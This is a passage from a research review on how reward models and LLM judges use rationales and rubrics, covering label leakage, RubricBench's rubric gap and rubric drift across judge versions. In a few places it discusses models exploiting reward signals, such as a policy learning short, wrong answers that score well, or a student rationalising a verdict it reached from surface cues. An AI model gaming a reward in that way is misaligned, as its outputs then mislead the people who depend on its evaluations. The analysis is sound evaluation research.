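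As a control similar to Wu's experiment with swapped choices, a developer could reverse a random sample of labels, generate rationales for them, and run the usual filter. If the reversed labels pass the filter almost as often as the real ones, it mainly measures whether the generator followed the hint.

Rubric filters are somewhat stronger because the judge also sees the two responses and can notice a false claim. But the judge may then identify the winner without the rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the judges in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, agreed with people on 76.6% of pairs in one benchmark with no rubric. With such a judge, a blank rubric would presumably pass most of the time, so a pass rate means little unless it is compared with the judge's agreement rate without a rubric.

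The order of the images also affects the result. Gemini's 76.6% is the average of 91.7% with the images in the benchmark's original order and 61.5% with the order reversed. If a filter always puts the winner in the position the judge favours, even a useless rubric will usually pass. Running the check in both orders would fix this but would double the number of judge calls.

A rubric also passes or fails as a whole, so useless criteria can remain in it alongside a useful one. In CDRRM, Liu and colleagues examined an existing set of rubrics and found that most had at least seven criteria. Randomly removing a few from each and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. They interpret this as redundancy. It also means that a rubric can recover the label without showing which criterion, if any, the annotator used.

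One of CDRRM's own test cases has the same problem. Two responses explain whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language, and the rejected one stops in the middle of its closing sentence. CDRRM's rubric requires a complete answer and a clear conclusion. The judge picks the correct response and marks it as meeting both rules, although it has no separate conclusion. The first rule is enough to decide the case, so checking only the verdict would not reveal that the judge misapplied the second.

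### Label leakage

The simplest way for a rationale to pass a consistency filter is to repeat the label. "Response A is better" lets any reader recover the label perfectly but explains nothing. Researchers call it label leakage when a rationale restates or paraphrases the label, so that a model can get the answer from it without following any reasoning. A consistency filter can't penalise leakage, because leaked labels are the easiest to recover. The RationalRewards format practically guarantees some leakage because it requires each rationale to name a winner for each aspect.

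People also leak labels when they write explanations. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, studied explanations that crowdworkers had written for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Other people, shown the explanation and the options but not the question, guessed the answer for 43% of explanations in one dataset and 78% in another. The researchers also sorted 1,221 explanations from the first dataset by hand and found that 44.8% gave away the answer without adding background knowledge. One explanation, for a question about where to find a cheap book, was just "discount shop retail shop".

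*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a method for scoring rationales without giving credit for leakage. It has three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The researchers then measure which words its predictions depend on. They use a small model because it can't follow complicated reasoning and has to rely on giveaways.
2. A second model rewrites the suspicious words as though each possible answer were correct. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the real label stays the same.
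3. An evaluator trains on all these versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. It has to learn to ignore the giveaways and use whatever remains.

The score is the average of log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question), where the second probability comes from a model that never sees a rationale. A score of zero means the rationale adds nothing usable. Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of rationale on true-or-false questions, first with the three safeguards removed and then with them in place.

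| Rationale | Score without safeguards | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4's rationale | 0.501 | 0.283 |

Without safeguards, a rationale that states the answer scores more than five times as high as one that gives relevant facts. Its score of 0.673 is close to log 2 ≈ 0.693, the most any rationale could add for someone who would otherwise guess at random between two answers. RORA reduces this score almost to zero and barely changes the score for relevant facts. GPT-4's rationales lose almost half their score, which suggests that much of their apparent value came from giving away the answer. They still score highest under RORA, and human raters also preferred them to those of the three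 other models tested.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on question answering, and preference data would be harder. "Response B gives the wrong date" points strongly to the winner but is also a real reason. "Response A is clearer" might be an observation or just another way of saying that A won. RORA also can't detect when a rationale relies on a criterion the annotator didn't use. If A is shorter, pointing this out adds information and would earn credit even if the annotator cared only about accuracy.

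Leakage could affect training as well as evaluation. A label-conditioned rationale usually favours the winner from its first sentence, so a student trained to imitate such text has to pick a side before writing any analysis. It could learn to predict the winner from surface features, such as sharp colours, and then write four paragraphs supporting that prediction. Because the student's rationale comes before its verdict, Wang and colleagues assume that the rationale determines the verdict, but the order alone doesn't establish that.

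The evidence that this happens in reward models trained on hinted critiques is still indirect. The crowdworker and RORA results show that leaks are common and that models use them, but neither involves a reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that writing reasons should make shortcuts harder, because a model can't easily justify a high score for a bad image. But they acknowledge that their student inherits the teacher's blind spots and that they haven't audited it thoroughly for bias. Researchers could look for shortcuts by giving the student a rationale for the other image halfway through and seeing whether its verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the student probably didn't get it from the rationale.

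### When a sufficient rationale is enough

A developer might reply that a reward model is meant to predict preferences, so a rationale that improves its predictions is useful whether or not it describes the annotator's actual reasons. Annotators may not know their own reasons either.

The RationalRewards results give this reply some support. Wang and colleagues used their student's scores to train an image editor, which raised its ImgEdit benchmark score from 3.52 to 3.84. A conventional reward model without rationales raised it to 3.66, and the larger teacher model raised it to 3.67. Although the student's rationales came from hints and an easy filter, they produced a better training signal than either alternative.

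A second experiment tests the rationales more directly. The student criticises an image and rewrites the user's request to fix the faults it found, and the image model tries again. If the named faults were irrelevant, fixing them shouldn't help. On a benchmark of physically realistic edits, this raised one image model's score from 41.07 to 48.12. However, a tool that rewrote requests without looking at any image reached 45.28, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on criticism. A second image model scored 49.71 at the start, 50.97 with that tool and 55.65 with criticism, so most of its gain did depend on criticism. These results suggest that the critiques often identify real faults, but they don't show that those faults decided the original labels.

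The developer's reply works best when new pairs resemble the training pairs. If the accurate response is also the shorter one in both sets, a model that favors shorter responses will still choose correctly. The reply also works when the developer would endorse the generator's criterion, such as factual accuracy, even if the annotator used a different one.

The reward model works less well once it is used to train another model, because that model learns to produce whatever earns a high reward. If the rationales gave brevity as the reason for preferring an answer, the trained model may produce short, wrong answers, which were rare in the labelled pairs. The filter doesn't detect this problem, because every rationale recovered its label on the pairs where brevity and accuracy went together.

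The reply also fails if the developer wants to learn what annotators value. Suppose a company reads 10,000 filtered rationales, finds that most mention structure, and tells its writers to add more headings. The generator may have mentioned structure because headings are easy to point to, and the annotators may have chosen those responses for their content.

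## Rubrics written from the prompt alone

A developer can also have a language model list what a good response should do from the user's request alone, without any responses or labels. A judge, often the same model, then checks each response against the list. Because the input doesn't include the label, the model can't tailor the criteria to justify it, and the method also works on prompts that nobody has labelled. But the criteria may not be the ones that matter to people.

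### From a request to a score

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents. The generator might write three criteria: explain that a blockchain is a shared record (weight 5), avoid jargon (weight 3) and give an everyday example (weight 1). Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use this formula to score a response y:

score(y) = Σ wₖ · v(cₖ, y) / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

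Here wₖ is the weight of criterion cₖ, and v(cₖ, y) is 1 if the judge decides the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A response that explains the shared record without jargon scores 8/9 ≈ 0.89. One that explains it with an everyday example but plenty of jargon scores 6/9 ≈ 0.67. The jargon criterion is easy to miss because the user never mentioned jargon. If the generator had left it out, the scores would be 5/6 ≈ 0.83 and 6/6 = 1, and the second response would win.

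### The RubricBench experiment

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such omissions matter. Its 1,147 labelled pairs come from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, and cover chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. Nine experts, including practitioners and doctoral students, wrote rubrics for the prompts. Two annotators worked independently on each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, dropping criteria that were subjective or inessential. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no questions.

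Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the model picked the labelled winner. The last column gives the rubric gap, the difference between the model's accuracy with the human rubric and its accuracy with its own.

| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
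| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek did worse than chance. Every model did better when it wrote a rubric first, but only these two gained more than five points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The experts who wrote them hadn't seen the responses either, so the missing responses alone don't explain why the models' rubrics were weak.

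More computation didn't close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rubrics GPT-4o-mini wrote for each prompt from 4 to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% when given two randomly chosen items from each human rubric, well above its score with a complete rubric it had written itself.

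*Support Vector Rubrics* reports a later test on the same pairs, in which GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. Self-written rubrics made no difference on average across five other judges, although they raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 56.5% to 64.4% and lowered Qwen3.5-397B's from 63.7% to 57.6%. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the gap may have changed.

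### Which criteria the models miss

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. Rubric recall is the share of human items that match at least one generated item. The hallucination rate is the share of generated items that match no human item, so even a sensible criterion counts as a hallucination if the experts left it out.

| Method for generating rubrics | Average number of items | Rubric recall | Hallucination rate |
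|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

The best method still missed almost half of the human items. CheckEval starts from general criteria chosen by people, which may explain its lead.

The hallucination rates are harder to interpret because they depend on rubric length. If the human rubric has five items and a model writes fifteen different ones, at least ten must go unmatched, so the rate is at least 67% even if the model's rubric covers everything in the human one. The matching rule is also strict. Two items match only if essentially the same responses would pass and fail both, so "is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "does it mention this concept?" Another language model did the matching and agreed with human checkers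 on 79% of a sample of 200 items.

Most unmatched items seem to be reasonable criteria that the experts did not choose. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was for its prompt. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones. The models' share is higher, but far too low to account for hallucination rates above 50%.

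### When a checklist reverses the verdict

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and that handles "all the cases". No short program can do this. The human rubric requires the response to state this limitation, list the queries it supports and provide code for those. The model's rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and to use a particular software library and programming pattern that the user never mentioned.

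Response A contains a partial converter but describes it as handling everything. Response B states that handling every query isn't feasible and includes a converter for a limited set. B scores higher under the human rubric because its description is honest about the converter's limits. The model's rubric ranks A higher because it rewards the claim of completeness and deducts points for B's stated limits.

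The example may be less clear-cut than this. Zhang and colleagues use the same request elsewhere to illustrate a judge misapplying a human rubric. One response attempts the conversion in code that doesn't compile, while the other compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments, and they fault the judge for choosing the second. If these are the same two responses, the preferred response appears to differ between the two accounts.

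In a second example, a user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Response A asks for the rate, and Response B assumes 3% and calculates an answer. The rate matters because a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 over 30 years at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so A fails for giving no number and B passes.

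The experts' criteria here also involve a choice about what users need. A response that asked for the rate and also gave a clearly labelled estimate at 3% would fail one of their three items, though many users would probably prefer it.

In both examples, the model turned the request into a list of requirements without checking whether a response should meet them. This is most damaging for safety prompts, where the better response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash picked the labelled winner in 25.3% of safety pairs with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human rubrics. One safety prompt asked for fetishistic content about a real celebrity, and the generated rubric rewarded detail.

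### What the rubric gap measures

Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. Each pair had a complex request, had a losing response with a superficial advantage, or had led model judges to reason badly. The advantage could be that the loser was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. When the loser has such an advantage, a generic criterion like "well organised" will often favour it. The choice of pairs therefore partly explains the low scores, and the rubric gap could be smaller on ordinary data.

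No one has measured the gap on ordinary pairs in the same way, but *Support Vector Rubrics* provides partial evidence. On three standard benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. Developers should therefore check that generated rubrics help a judge that already performs well without them.

A second limitation, which matters more for studying human reasons, is that the experts who wrote the rubrics were not the people who labelled the pairs. As with filtered rationales, 85% accuracy doesn't show that the labellers used these criteria. Low rubric recall shows only that a model's criteria differed from the experts'.

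*Support Vector Rubrics* found that criteria learned from HelpSteer3 labels predicted the labelled choices almost as well as rubrics written by human experts, with 82.8% accuracy against 83.1% using the same judge. But the two led to opposite verdicts on 26.8% of pairs. In one of these, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The labelled winner was a short reply that said just that. The human rubric rewarded complete information, so it favoured a longer reply with topics the user hadn't asked for. The experts evidently had a different idea of a good email from the labellers.

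### Errors in applying a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best judges disagreed with about 15% of the labels. The rubric could be wrong, the judge could have misapplied it, or the label could be a mistake or a matter of taste. To tell wrong rubrics from misapplied ones, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 random pairs with each kind of rubric, and compared their judgments with Gemini's.

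| Judge | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human rubrics with Gemini's lowered agreement with the labels by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini did the judging. Replacing human judges with Gemini lowered it by seven to nine points. With human rubrics, Gemini missed 17% of the labels and people missed 8%, so roughly half of Gemini's errors seem to come from how it applied the rubrics. These figures come from only 100 pairs, however, so each could be off by five to ten points.

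The study also lacks a test of people judging without a rubric. People might score close to 92% unaided, in which case the human rubric would add little and the main finding would be that following Gemini's rubric makes people worse at judging. That would still be a good reason not to trust Gemini's rubric, but it would be weaker evidence about the quality of the experts' rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues describe several ways judges misapplied human rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that Response B didn't provide one, then chose B for its better explanation. In another, a user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both responses failed the NFL requirement and chose the one that met more of the remaining items, as if they were all equally important.

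A third case looks more like a fault in the rubric. Two responses about drinking enough water met every item, so the judge made up another criterion to choose between them. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error in applying the rubric, but any judge forced to choose between two responses that fully satisfy a rubric would have to go beyond it.

### Stricter than the experts

Model judges can also disagree with people about how well a response has to meet a criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 machine-learning experts and had three of them check each AI-written research plan against a rubric. Model judges agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts said a plan failed an item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most said it passed.

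The difference may come partly from different grading standards. The team's grading method counts an item as met only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines, including ones on detail, justification and cost. The experts generally counted an item as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. A model extracted these rubrics from published papers rather than writing them from a prompt alone, but the same disagreement over partial success could arise with any rubric.

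A judge's strictness can change which response wins even when all judges use the same criteria. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted items. Response A partly meets four of them, and Response B fully meets two and misses the rest. A gets four points from a lenient judge and none from a strict one, while B gets two from both.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same tendency in essays that people had scored on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. When a model judge's score differed from the human score, it was lower 97% to 99.5% of the time. Adding a constant to the judges' scores brought their accuracy to within about a point of the human raters' accuracy, or above it, on every trait. This suggests that the judges mostly scored more strictly, which a developer can correct with a sample of human scores.

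Models can be as good as people at applying a rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with experts on whether responses met individual criteria in finance, consulting and physics tasks. On 367 criteria that the researchers, who weren't experts, also checked, the model agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time and the researchers did so 64.0% of the time. For specialised work, a developer might do better with a model than with a person who doesn't know the field.

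### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

Giving the generator rubrics that experts wrote for similar prompts can improve the rubric it writes. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tests this on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. For each new question, a search system finds 20 similar ones, and the generator, Qwen3-14B, receives their rubrics before writing its own.

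At a fixed similarity threshold, the share of physicians' criteria that the generator missed fell from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. A judge then scored responses with the generated and physician-written rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.426 to 0.545, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

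One question came from someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The physicians' rubric covers specific emergencies, such as what to do if the umbilical cord slips out before the baby. It also penalises advice that a person in labour couldn't carry out herself. Without examples, the generator wrote mostly general criteria about warning signs and urgent transfer.

That rubric also subtracts points for good behaviour. Dhole's scoring method adds up the points for every criterion that a response meets, so only criteria that describe bad behaviour should have negative points. But the generator gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", and made the same mistake with four other criteria. A response that met all ten criteria would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero. This kind of error may help explain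 why rubrics generated without examples gave an average score of −0.035, compared with 0.366 for the physicians' rubrics.

Some of the benefit of examples may come from learning the format. Randomly chosen examples raised the average score to 0.397 but the correlation only to 0.466. Examples drawn from similar questions raised the correlation further, so their content probably helped too, but they also made the rubrics more repetitive. A rubric might reward advice to transfer the patient and separately penalise leaving it out, which counts the same mistake twice.

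### Testing criteria on strong and weak models

Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues published in October 2026, also gives the generator example responses, but no preference labels. It works in three stages:

1. The generator writes five draft rubrics. The system tests their criteria on responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a much weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. It keeps the draft whose criteria the strong model passes more often than the weak one by the widest average margin.
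2. The generator looks for missing criteria in several ways. For example, it writes a deliberately bad response that the rubric might overlook, and a separate model call identifies the faults.
3. The system removes criteria that the weak model passes more often than the strong one by over ten percentage points, along with those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

The second and third stages then run again. On four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, the average rank correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.364 for the chosen draft to 0.428 for the finished rubric. For two of the benchmarks, the generator also had expert-written reasoning or example answers. A small model trained on health questions with the rubrics scored 4.5% higher on physicians' criteria than the same model trained with the strongest competing method.

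On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the labelled winner 59.8% of the time, excluding close calls where the two scores differed by 0.10 or less. These close calls made up almost half of the comparisons. OpenRubrics, which Liu and colleagues trained on contrasts between preferred and rejected responses, reached 57.5% on its own selection of clear cases. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they don't suggest that either method has closed the rubric gap.

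Tkachenko and colleagues also tried adding expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset and found no improvement, which seems to conflict with Dhole's results. They suggest that the tasks differed too much, or that their detailed instructions already covered what the model could learn from examples. Dhole searched for similar questions and used a smaller generator, so both results could be right.

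Rubricon's main test relies on the assumption that the stronger model's responses are better. This assumption is usually reasonable, but the test could remove criteria that models tend to miss. If GPT-5.1 often guessed an interest rate and Llama more often asked for one, "asks for the missing rate" would look like a bad criterion, and the system would delete it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which still takes far less time than writing them from scratch.

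## Rubric drift: criteria that change while the labels stay fixed

Having models revise their own rubrics barely narrowed the gap on RubricBench, but revision can still change which criteria a rubric contains. Rubric drift is a change over time in a rubric's criteria, or in how a judge applies them, while the labels they should explain stay fixed. It can happen when graders change their criteria as they read, developers rewrite the rubric, a new judge model applies the same wording differently, or a retrained generator produces new criteria.

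### Graders who change their criteria as they read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied people using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

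Nine people who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Seven participants started with criteria, and two started by grading some outputs.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a rule that the extracted names should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the names were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call these changes criteria drift.

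An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would therefore be graded bad early in the session and good later. Several participants went back to change their grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. If nobody corrects such labels, a rationale generator may have to invent a difference between two similar outputs to explain why one was graded good and the other bad.

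Shankar and colleagues doubt that people can fix their criteria in advance, because they need criteria to grade outputs but discover many of them while grading. A longer session might not solve this, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. The researchers compare this to teachers who update a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. However, the study had only nine people do one short task, so it can't show whether criteria eventually settle.

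*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether their standards had changed or they were just reacting to those outputs.

People can judge the same item differently without changing their criteria. For example, someone may value clarity as much as before but find an idea less clear on a second reading. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was only 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but originality, clarity and six other qualities mattered about as much to those ratings as before.

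### Rubrics that developers rewrite

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes a change in the instructions given to labellers. Labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A training label that favours a useful answer with a false detail could be correct under the first instructions and wrong under the second. A generator that used the later instructions to explain that label would have to overlook the false detail or find another reason for the choice.

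In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), another OpenAI team notes that safety labels can go out of date when guidelines change, and that new or corrected labels are expensive. The team instead breaks the guidelines into narrow statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and has a model check whether each is true of a response. The developers then set rules for how the answers affect the response's ranking. If they later decide apologies are undesirable, a label recording that a response contains one is still correct, but an overall preference based on the old policy may not be.

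Some systems now revise rubrics automatically during training, often for reasons unrelated to what people preferred. A common training method generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is accurate, an accuracy criterion adds the same amount to each score, so it has no effect on training. The rubric-update prompt in *AMARIS* (2026) therefore lowers the weight of basic tasks the model has mastered and moves on to stylistic goals, such as Socratic reasoning. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces criteria that every current response fully satisfies.

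Many of the older labels may still reflect accuracy, because the responses annotators compared differed in accuracy. If the revised rubric mostly covers style, a judge using it on those pairs could choose the wrong response, or choose the right one for a reason the annotators never considered.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tries to prevent rubric drift by allowing revisions to clarify a criterion but not change what it requires. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a response can't pass just by mentioning that guidelines vary by region. Each revision has to improve agreement with reference judgments on held-out responses and pass a separate check that the criterion's meaning is unchanged.

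Even with these restrictions, training changed 45.2% of the physician-written criteria for health conversations, 29.8% of the criteria for biomedical questions and 60.6% of those for dental images. These percentages include changes to tags that record how a criterion applies when a fact in the prompt changes. Fan and Yoon warn that revising criteria in response to the outputs of the model being trained (the "policy") risks "drifting toward what the policy already does".

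### The same rubric with a new judge

A rubric's wording can stay the same while a new judge model applies it differently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, each of which has a different effect on preference pairs. In this invented example, the old judge gives Response A 7 points and Response B 6:

| What changes | New scores (A, B) | New verdict | Suggested remedy |
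|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | 5, 4 | A still wins | Adjust the scores |
| Order | 5, 6 | B wins | Score everything again |
| Ability to distinguish responses | 6, 6 | Tie | Don't use the new judge |

Zhang and Yang tested neighbouring versions of three open-weight models on the same research proposals with the same rubric. Switching to the newer version replaced 37% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this turnover could come from random variation between runs.

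The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific justifications for each, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. A developer who read only its rationales could easily have missed that its scores had become almost useless.

Changes in strictness can also be large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of papers accepted by model reviewers fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that 12 judges correlated similarly with human essay scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Strictness does not change a preference verdict if it applies equally to both responses, but with a fixed pass mark these judges would pass very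 different numbers of essays.

A new prompt can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) includes a test in which the judge model and the listed criteria stay the same, but the prompt has a new instruction to "reserve 4 for flawless work". Developers therefore need to record the full prompt as well as the rubric and model version. Rescoring a fixed sample also helps. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes.

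Judges can also weigh criteria differently when a rubric doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight judges which response won on each of five criteria. The judges were supposed to declare no winner if each response was better on at least one criterion, but they picked one anyway in 9% to 81% of such cases. Reasoning-enabled models made this mistake only twice in 9,720 judgments. However, if a rubric doesn't say whether accuracy outweighs brevity, even a model that follows instructions perfectly has to settle that itself to choose a winner, and a model that later replaces it may settle it differently.

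People can also interpret the same criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which people rate individual qualities as well as overall preference. Their rule declared a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's strict preferences in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other people's ratings. The rule and the preference labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how people rated the responses on each criterion. A judge can therefore apply a rubric faithfully and fail to reproduce a particular annotator's choice.

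### Generators that learn new criteria

Retraining a rubric generator can change its criteria even if its instructions stay the same. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one model alternates between learning to write responses and learning to write rubrics. During training, the share of criteria that were just short labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, while the share containing concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%.

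The model practises writing rubrics on pairs of varied responses that its old rubric barely separated. A frozen judge scores both responses using the new rubric, and the generator earns:

reward = new margin / max(|old margin|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

The new margin is positive if the new rubric favours the same response as the old one. Suppose the old rubric gave two responses 0.62 and 0.60, a margin of 0.02. A new rubric that gives them 0.70 and 0.60 gets the maximum reward of 1, because its margin of 0.10 divided by 0.05 is 2, which is above the maximum. If the new rubric reverses those scores, it gets −1, even if people would agree with the reversal.

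The method therefore keeps the old rubric's ordering on the pairs where that ordering is least reliable. If the old scores were tied, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. Training used only the prompts from a preference dataset, so no preference labels could correct these choices. The resulting rubrics did better on RewardBench 2, where the better response is known, averaging 49.2% against 46.0% for a similar method that switched between the two tasks on a fixed schedule. This is evidence that the verdicts improved, but the criteria could still differ from those behind the older labels.

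### How equal agreement can hide a change

A developer might check for drift by comparing both versions of a rubric with the old labels. Suppose each version agrees with the labels on 80 of 100 pairs. Each contradicts 20 labels, but not necessarily the same 20. Every verdict has only two options, so the versions agree with each other when both match a label or both contradict it. The number of disagreements is 20 + 20, minus twice the number of labels that both contradict:

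| Labels both versions contradict | Pairs on which the versions disagree |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 0 | 40 |

If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 4 would overlap and the versions would disagree on about 32 pairs. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, the learned and expert-written rubrics each matched about 83% of the labels. They disagreed on 26.8% of pairs, close to the roughly 28% expected if their errors were unrelated.

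Developers should therefore compare the two versions' verdicts directly and read the pairs where they differ. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the criteria were the same, since the more accurate response may also be the shorter one in every pair.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) argues that after a judge is replaced, accuracy alone can't show why the measured preferences changed. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding et al., 2026) found that rubric revisions can preserve agreement on a benchmark while shifting verdicts outside it, and that models trained on those verdicts inherit the shift.

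### When a changed rubric is a better one

Some drift probably improves the criteria. Shankar's participants noticed problems they hadn't thought of, and a more experienced grader may have better reasons than a beginner. New criteria can also cover behaviour that was absent from the original data. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a model began putting irrelevant Python code in its answers. The original rubric had no criterion for this, but the updated one penalised it, and the behaviour became less common.

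The evidence from Tian and colleagues is stronger because they trained models to write video scripts with revised rubrics, then scored the scripts on 12 fixed metrics. The average score was 75.80 out of 100 when criteria were replaced during training, compared with 71.98 when each prompt's rubric stayed fixed. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and scored the scripts, so it may have favoured its own standards, but people who compared scripts blind also preferred those from models trained with revised criteria. This supports using revised criteria to train models to write better scripts, but not to explain older preferences.

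A rubric can also help because it suits one stage of training. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model using only their final rubric, its score on difficult health questions rose from 8.83 to 9.04. The score reached 10.56 in ordinary training with a fixed rubric, and 13.02 when they updated the rubric throughout training. These are single training runs, but they suggest that the final criteria weren't simply a better description of a good answer.

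Another check is to have people rate an unchanged item again alongside the new outputs. Zhang, Wang and Chen had researchers rate ideas in two rounds, with one idea repeated in both. Between rounds, they tuned a model to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared after they adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. That idea's average rating had risen by 0.44 points out of 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the correction was uncertain.

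For preference labels, the most direct test would be to have the original annotators choose again on pairs where the old rubric matches the label and the new one doesn't, without seeing their old labels or either rubric. If they mostly repeat their choices, the new rubric has departed from their preferences. Only if they agree with the new rubric clearly more than 50% of the time would the result suggest that it reflects their current judgment better, since random choices would agree with it about half the time. The annotators should make a fresh choice rather than defend the old one, because the choice-blindness experiments showed that people can justify choices they never made.

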